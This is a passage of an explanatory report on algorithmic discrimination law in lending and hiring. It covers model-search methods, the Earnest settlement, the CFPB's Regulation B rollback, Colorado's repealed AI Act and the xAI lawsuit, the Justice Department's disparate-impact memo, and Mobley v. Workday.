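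The test did not measure whether the smaller gap lasted. Amsterdam's correction reversed on new welfare applicants, and pymetrics' precautions did not prevent adverse impact in many jobs, so a lender shouldn't assume that it will last. Searching through many models also risks choosing one that scored best only by chance. Suppose a lender tests 100 models on 1,000 applicants from each group, and every model has a true impact ratio of 0.80. The measured ratios will vary by about 0.03 through chance, so the best of the 100 could appear to reach 0.88. (The effect is smaller if the models mostly approve the same people.) The monitor's sample of 100,000 applicants greatly reduced this problem, but all of them applied in the same three months. A lender should therefore test its chosen model again on later applicants, and keep measuring the gap once the model is in use.

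No search can cover every possible model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites other work from 2025 that calls the range of alternatives vast and proposes limiting the search to a reasonable amount of time and money. The paper also notes that lenders usually search among versions of one type of model. In a mortgage case study, it recommends comparing different types too, because the choice of type can affect fairness before tuning begins. The monitor's search stayed within Upstart's existing inputs and type of model, so it could have missed better options. The monitor also had no repayment records for refused applicants.

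### What Massachusetts required of Earnest

Upstart volunteered for its monitorship, whereas the student lender Earnest changed its practices after an investigation. Earnest reached a $2.5 million settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general, which Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) date to 10 July 2025. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the terms and records that Earnest denies the allegations.

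The attorney general challenged two of Earnest's practices in particular. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of a borrower's college, so a careful borrower could pay more because others from the same college had defaulted. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders (permanent residents), before considering whether they could repay. The attorney general alleged that this risked discrimination by national origin, and that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

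Earnest must now test its models and its automatic rejection rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep a list of its models with their training data, settings and test results, and report to the attorney general for several years. It must also stop using the default rate and a college's rank.

These duties would make a repeat of the alleged faults much easier to find, but no clause requires Earnest to search for a less discriminatory model. If a test finds a gap, Earnest must make sure its model complies with the law, which leaves open how much accuracy it must give up. The ban on two inputs is easy to enforce, but other facts about an applicant's education could partly replace those inputs.

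### The end of the federal rule on lending

Examiners from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) once told some credit card lenders to look for less discriminatory models after finding that the lenders' models contributed to racial gaps, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The examiners relied on Regulation B, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which had included a disparate-impact test since 1977.

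The CFPB proposed dropping that test in November 2025 and finalised the change on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB concluded that these words don't cover unintended effects. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, points out that the old rule relied on evidence that Congress had intended a test of effects.

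Opponents have asked two federal courts to strike down the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. One plaintiff is BLDS, a consulting firm that worked on the Upstart monitorship and has a commercial interest in fair-lending tests. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case in October.

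Unless a court intervenes, a lender's duties now depend more on the type of loan and the borrower's state. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, including by adopting a proxy for that purpose. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, is unchanged, and so are state laws on disparate impact. The change matters most for products such as Upstart's personal loans in states without a disparate impact law, where a lender has much less reason to look for a Model B.

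Some states are going further. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature has passed a bill to step up enforcement. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025, and lenders are challenging them in court. These lenders say that a mortgage lender must now prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). Under the usual test, the claimant has to prove that such an alternative did exist.

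Shifting the burden of proof to the lender is reasonable because the lender has the data and the model, while a refused applicant has neither. But if the number of possible models is almost unlimited, nobody can prove that none of them would have discriminated less. A fairer rule would require the lender to show that it searched reasonably, recorded the results and had a good reason for the model it chose.

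### Whether the search itself discriminates

The New Jersey lenders also argue that the surest way to comply is to take race into account, which federal law forbids in credit decisions. A search does require data on race, or estimates of it, to measure the gap. In the example, the bank would choose Model B because of its results for group 2. At least ten people in group 1 would lose a loan that Model A would have given them, and they could say they lost it because of race.

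In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The firefighters had already studied for the exam and passed it. A bank that compares models before using them has not promised anyone a loan, and the model it picks will apply the same rules to every applicant without data on their race. The bank's legal position is therefore stronger than New Haven's, though a court could still object to its motive for choosing that model.

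The risk probably depends on how the lender uses race. Choosing between two finished models that ignore race seems the safest approach. Adversarial debiasing may be riskier, because it uses information about race to train the model. Upstart's adjustment for certain colleges is easier still to challenge, because it treats a college differently according to the race of its students. A lender worried about both kinds of lawsuit could begin by removing inputs that add little accuracy but widen the gap, since it would also have a business reason to simplify its model.

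## Colorado's repealed duty and the American dispute over unequal outcomes

In May 2024 Colorado adopted the first broad state law on AI in the United States, mainly to stop AI systems from discriminating. The state repealed it two years later, before it had applied. Under the replacement, companies must tell people about automated decisions but have no special duty to prevent discrimination. The repeal followed a lawsuit over whether a company discriminates when it changes a system to make outcomes more equal, a question that also worries lenders who search for fairer models. The federal government argues that it does, and that a state therefore can't require such changes. No court has decided whether a law like Colorado's is invalid for that reason.

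### What the 2024 Act would have required

The 2024 Act covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about education, jobs, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or public benefits. Developers and deployers had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of *algorithmic discrimination*. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, quotes the Act's definition in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The definition covered any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavoured people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic, so it included both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

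A bank that used a credit model would have had to run a risk-management programme and assess the model's impact every year. If the bank had bought the model, the developer would have had to give the bank a summary of the types of training data and a description of known harmful uses. The developer would also have had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the model had discriminated, or was reasonably likely to have done so. Courts would have presumed that a company meeting these requirements had used reasonable care, unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

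A duty of care about outcomes can cover faults that a rule on data, such as the EU's Article 10, would miss. Colorado's duty covered discrimination from any source, including a badly chosen label or cut-off. But the Act did not specify a fairness measure or how large a gap was too large. The word "unlawful" left those questions to existing discrimination law. The Act's main effect would have been to make companies look for discrimination, rather than to change what counts as discrimination.

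### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024 despite "reservations" about its effect on the technology industry. Within weeks, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the senator who had introduced the bill announced they wanted to revise it. In August 2025, Weiser called the law "really problematic". Legislators met that month for a special session, partly to fix the law, but only postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

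xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that the Act violated free speech and equal protection, regulated business outside Colorado, and was too vague to follow. On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, the first time it had intervened against a state's regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The court agreed the same day. This says nothing about the strength of the argument, because federal law lets the government join any equal protection case that it certifies as important.

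Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, written by Levi and Ghaemmaghami for the law firm Skadden, gives the lawsuit and federal pressure as the likely reasons. Both probably hastened the repeal, but Colorado's own leaders had wanted to change the Act for nearly two years before anyone sued.

The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, though the state may be unable to enforce it for some time. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces an order of 27 April, made at the parties' request. The order protects xAI and other companies from enforcement over anything they do up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. It covers the old Act and any replacement passed in the same session. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the state's final rules to request the injunction. If Colorado adopts the rules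 on 20 December, xAI files on 17 January and the court rules on 1 April, the attorney general could never penalise a violation that took place before 16 April.

Even after that, enforcement may be light. The legislature gave Weiser's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require an extra 0.4 of an employee. In October the department told companies that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapted. Crenshaw (2026), responding for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues that such a promise doesn't bind anyone and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The complaint about timing is reasonable, since the rules could appear only days before the law takes effect.

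### What the replacement kept

The table compares the repealed Act with Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No special duty |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Deployers | No duty |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Developers, within 90 days | No duty |
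| Training data | Developers summarise the types of data for deployers | Developers describe the categories of data for deployers, as far as they know them |
| Notice before a decision | Deployers must give it | Deployers must give it, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After a refusal | Reasons, correction of wrong data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | An explanation of the software's role within 30 days and, on request, a way to correct wrong data and human review if commercially reasonable |
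| Liability under existing discrimination law | Unchanged | Developers and deployers share it according to fault |
| Enforcement of the Act | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The 2024 Act already provided for human review in appeals, although Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe the right as new. The larger change is that the remaining duties mostly concern a decision about one person, while discrimination often shows only when someone compares many decisions.

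The imaginary bank that judged applicants by postcode, and so refused most of the city's ethnic minority applicants, shows the difference. Under the 2026 Act, each refused applicant would learn that software had influenced the decision, could ask what kinds of data it had used, and could ask a person to reconsider. The reviewer must have the power to overrule the software and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the software's output. Some creditworthy applicants would probably get their loans this way. The right to correct data wouldn't help refused applicants, because their postcodes are accurate and the right doesn't cover predictions or scores. The bank wouldn't have to compare outcomes across ethnic groups, and applicants couldn't do so themselves because each sees only their own refusal.

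Colorado's main duties would largely not apply to the hospital score that predicted cost. Most health providers in the state are exempt from those duties except when they make decisions about jobs, and need only give patients a general notice that they use such technology. They must explain more when they use software to decide who gets financial help.

Colorado's new Act covers more hiring software than New York City's audit law does. It would cover a résumé-scoring program that affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor, even if the employer gave other tests equal weight.

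The provisions on liability could matter more than the notices. Under the 2026 Act, rejected applicants can't sue over a missing notice, but they can still sue under the state's discrimination laws, and the Act confirms that the software's developer may be liable as well as the employer. If a court awarded an applicant $100,000 and found the developer 70% at fault, the developer's share would be $70,000, and a contract clause making the employer pay that share would generally be void. This liability gives developers a reason to test their products even without a duty to do so. But developers are liable only if the employer used the software as they intended or advertised, and the applicant still has to prove discrimination without the impact assessments that the 2024 Act would have produced.

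### The argument that the duty was itself discriminatory

Suppose an employer in Colorado uses software to choose 850 people for interviews from 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. The software picks 500 white applicants and 350 Black ones, an impact ratio of 0.70. The employer believes the software is sound but can't be sure that a court would agree, and the 2024 Act allowed penalties of $20,000 per violation. The safest course is to adjust the software until it picks, say, 459 white and 391 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.85. That change, which the employer made with race in mind, moves 41 interviews from white applicants to Black applicants.

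The Justice Department expressed this fear in its complaint, which the Clearinghouse quotes, warning that under such a law "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution forbids a state to treat people differently by race unless this is necessary to achieve a compelling purpose. A state may not avoid this limit by pressing private companies to do what it can't do itself. xAI adds that Colorado could not meet this test, because the Act contained no findings that AI systems were discriminating, and the Supreme Court doesn't accept a general wish to remedy society's past discrimination as a compelling purpose.

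The department developed the theory at length in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a memo on the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the office, and Joshua Craddock, a deputy, signed it on 9 June. They argue that nearly every hiring method puts some group at a disadvantage, so a law that penalises gaps makes employers watch the racial results of everything they do. They also argue that an employer who adopts a rule to change the racial balance is intentionally discriminating, even if the rule never mentions race. On that view, it wouldn't help the employer in the example that the adjusted software ignores race.

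The Justice Department also objected to an exception in the 2024 Act. The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded using a system for the sole purpose of expanding a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that this offered a safe harbour to any developer who built a model to favour certain races. That seems to stretch the text, since advertising a job more widely expands the pool of applicants but choosing among them does not. Still, a lender could have claimed that approving more people from one group expanded its pool of customers, and the Act didn't clearly rule this out. The exception was the easiest part of the law to attack, and legislators could probably have removed it with less loss than any other part.

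### What civil rights lawyers reply

Burrows, who chaired the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) until 2025, calls the department's claim incorrect and says the department offered no evidence that disparate-impact law forces employers to favour some groups. She argues that the law forbids only unjustified gaps and protects every group, including white people and men. Colorado's definition likewise covered only unlawful gaps and did not limit protection to minorities.

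Burrows cites a trucking company that rejected women based on a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. In 2021 the EEOC used disparate-impact law to win the women a settlement. Dropping a test like that gives each applicant, male or female, a more accurate assessment and doesn't require anyone to prefer women.

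Whether the 41 white applicants in the example have a grievance therefore depends on how the employer closed the gap. If the software had penalised breaks in employment that do not predict performance, removing that penalty would improve the selection, and the 41 had no better claim to an interview than the people who replaced them. If the developer added points to Black applicants' scores, the white applicants lost out because of race. But in 1991 Congress forbade employers to adjust test scores by race, so an employer could not lawfully comply with Colorado's Act that way. The difficult case is an accurate test that still produces a gap. The law allows the employer to keep the test, but an employer that doesn't trust the courts may weaken it anyway.

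Neither side has measured how often employers do this. Some developers may have overcorrected without any such law, since several language models favoured Black applicants and women in realistic hiring tests, though nobody has established why. Those results support xAI's warning that efforts to prevent bias can produce it. They also show why a duty of care could be useful, since Colorado's would have required developers to look for that bias too. A law that required companies to test for gaps in both directions, and to keep any method they could show was accurate, would address much of the department's concern.

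The Supreme Court has not decided whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection. It ruled for the white firefighters in *Ricci* under Title VII and expressly left the constitutional question open. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges this but relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court limited a voting rights provision to cases that suggest intentional discrimination. Burrows replies that *Callais* concerned a state that had deliberately drawn an electoral district by race, whereas Title VII's rules are neutral. The cases do differ, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. But Congress had also written a results test into the voting rights provision, and the Court narrowed it anyway, so employers and claimants can't assume that the present law will survive.

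### The argument from free speech

xAI's other main argument is that Colorado would have made it change what Grok says. The company states that it designed Grok to follow evidence without regard to "political correctness". xAI chooses Grok's training texts and tunes its answers, and it treats the result as its own speech. If the Act required it to remove discrimination that Colorado disliked while allowing discrimination in favour of diversity, xAI argues, the state would be imposing a viewpoint. The Supreme Court has held that a state may not make a business express a message it rejects.

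This argument is more convincing for an essay about racial justice than for a score used to decide who gets a mortgage. Discrimination law has always restricted some words. The Supreme Court observed in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without becoming a regulation of speech. An instruction to reject an applicant is similar, whether a manager or a model writes it.

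General chatbots complicate matters because the same model can write essays and screen applicants. xAI says that employers can use Grok to sort résumés and that mortgage brokers can use it to process applications. Retraining Grok to do these jobs without discrimination might also change its answers to political questions. The 2026 Act sensibly excludes a chatbot if nobody markets or sets it up for important decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. A developer can therefore keep its chatbot outside the law by giving up business that involves such decisions.

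xAI also complained that the 2024 Act covered any Colorado resident, even one whom a hospital treated in another state, and that it never defined "reasonable care" or "historical discrimination". Courts have long experience of judging reasonable care in negligence cases, but how far back "historical" discrimination goes is a fair question.

By mid-November 2026 no court had ruled on any of these claims. The repeal removed the duty of care and the diversity exception, the targets of xAI's main arguments, so the company would need different arguments against the new law. It could still object to the notices as compelled speech. A state that passed a law like Colorado's first one would face the same constitutional doubts, with no ruling to guide it.

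### How federal policy reversed

Two years before it joined xAI's lawsuit, the federal government was trying to use existing laws to do much of what Colorado wanted. In a joint statement that the Department of Justice published in April 2024, nine agencies promised to apply those laws to automated systems. The EEOC had issued guidance on how hiring algorithms could cause disparate impact. The consumer finance regulator had warned lenders that they had to give reasons for a refusal even when their model was too complex to explain. The Federal Trade Commission had imposed a severe kind of data guardrail by making companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

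President Trump reversed this approach in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025, and the consumer finance regulator dropped it from lending rules in April 2026. On 4 June 2026 the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that follows the president's order, according to K-12 Dive.

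Another order, also from December 2025, set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and it singled out Colorado's. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the federal government needs a court or Congress to do that. But the threat of a lawsuit can be enough when a state already doubts its own law, as Colorado did.

The June memo redefines what a claimant would have to prove, which goes further than changing enforcement priorities. Under its approach, an employer would be liable for a gap only if the circumstances suggest that the employer probably intended to discriminate. Courts would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job, and the employer would need to show only that its method is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. A claimant who proposes an alternative would have to prove that it works just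 as well, including on cost, and would lose if that is reasonably debatable.

This standard would exclude most of the AI bias that researchers have documented, including the bias in the hospital score, because the developers probably did not intend it. Searching for a less discriminatory model would also lose much of its legal value, because a fairer model that costs slightly more would not count as an alternative.

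The memo's standard is not yet the law. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* reports that the opinion doesn't have the force of a court ruling, but will probably make things harder for workers who take complaints to the EEOC. Crowell & Moring warn employers that applicants can still sue them for disparate impact, and that defendants are likely to use the memo's arguments.

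States also continue to regulate. Illinois forbids employers to use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. California's new privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

### Suing a software vendor without an AI law

*Mobley v. Workday* shows what applicants can attempt under older laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected for all of them. He alleges that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

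Mobley first had to show that he could sue Workday. Federal employment law applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Mobley had not applied to work for Workday itself. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but let the case continue on the theory that it was an agent of employers. If, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to Workday's software the rejection of some applicants and the advancement of others, Workday was doing work that employers traditionally do themselves, unlike a company that supplies only a spreadsheet. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact.

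The reasoning is attractive because, if only employers were liable, a vendor could sell the same faulty software to thousands of them and leave each to answer for a small part of the harm. But the court assumed in its ruling that Mobley's allegations were true, and he still has to prove them. Colorado's new Act gives applicants there a clearer basis for suing developers under state law.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a *collective action*, a lawsuit that other people in the same position can choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's software had declined to recommend since September 2020. Workday said in court filings that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in that period, so the group could be very large. The judge decided only that these applicants had enough in common to be told about the case.

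The Office of Legal Counsel's memo does not address age discrimination. It explains that the Constitution restricts distinctions by age much less than distinctions by race, so disparate-impact law raises fewer problems for age. The age claim is therefore safer from the memo's arguments than Mobley's race claim. But two federal appeals courts have held that employees can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law and job applicants cannot. Those decisions don't bind the court in California, though a higher court could agree with them.

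Mobley must also show that the software, rather than the employers' own choices, put older applicants at a disadvantage. The evidence would have to come from thousands of employers with different jobs and settings. Averages could mislead, as they can in New York's audits, so the applicants' experts would need results for each kind of job, drawn from records that Workday and its customers hold.
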